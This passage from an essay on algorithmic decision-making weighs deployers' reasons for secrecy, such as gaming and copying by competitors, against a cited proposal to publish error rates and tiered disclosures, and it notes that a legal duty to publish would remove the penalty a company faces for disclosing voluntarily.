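Deployers lose by disclosing, and they have two respectable arguments for secrecy: applicants will game the system, and competitors will copy it. Detailed advice on recourse does carry some risk. Ustun and colleagues mention a crowdsourced effort to work out the formula behind Germany's Schufa credit score. But Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, point out that a deployer can publish its error rates without either risk. Knowing that 10% of a bank's refusals are wrong doesn't help anyone fake an application or copy a model.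 Cofone and Strandburg also don't count it as gaming when an applicant uses what she learns to become a better candidate.

Cofone and Strandburg suggest giving different information to different audiences, starting with error rates. If these rates differ sharply between groups, or if the errors are mostly of one kind (say, far more wrongful refusals than wrongful approvals), the deployer would have to disclose more unless it could justify its secrecy. They warn that deployers sometimes use concerns about gaming and trade secrets to hide poor decisions.

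The objection is still partly right. A company that pays for a re-review and finds 400 wrong refusals has produced evidence against itself, and if it publishes the result voluntarily, it will look worse than a competitor that never checked. A legal duty to publish would remove that disadvantage by applying to both companies, though it wouldn't protect either from complaints or lawsuits. Someone would also have to check that companies publish the figures, as KFF learned when it looked for CVS's.
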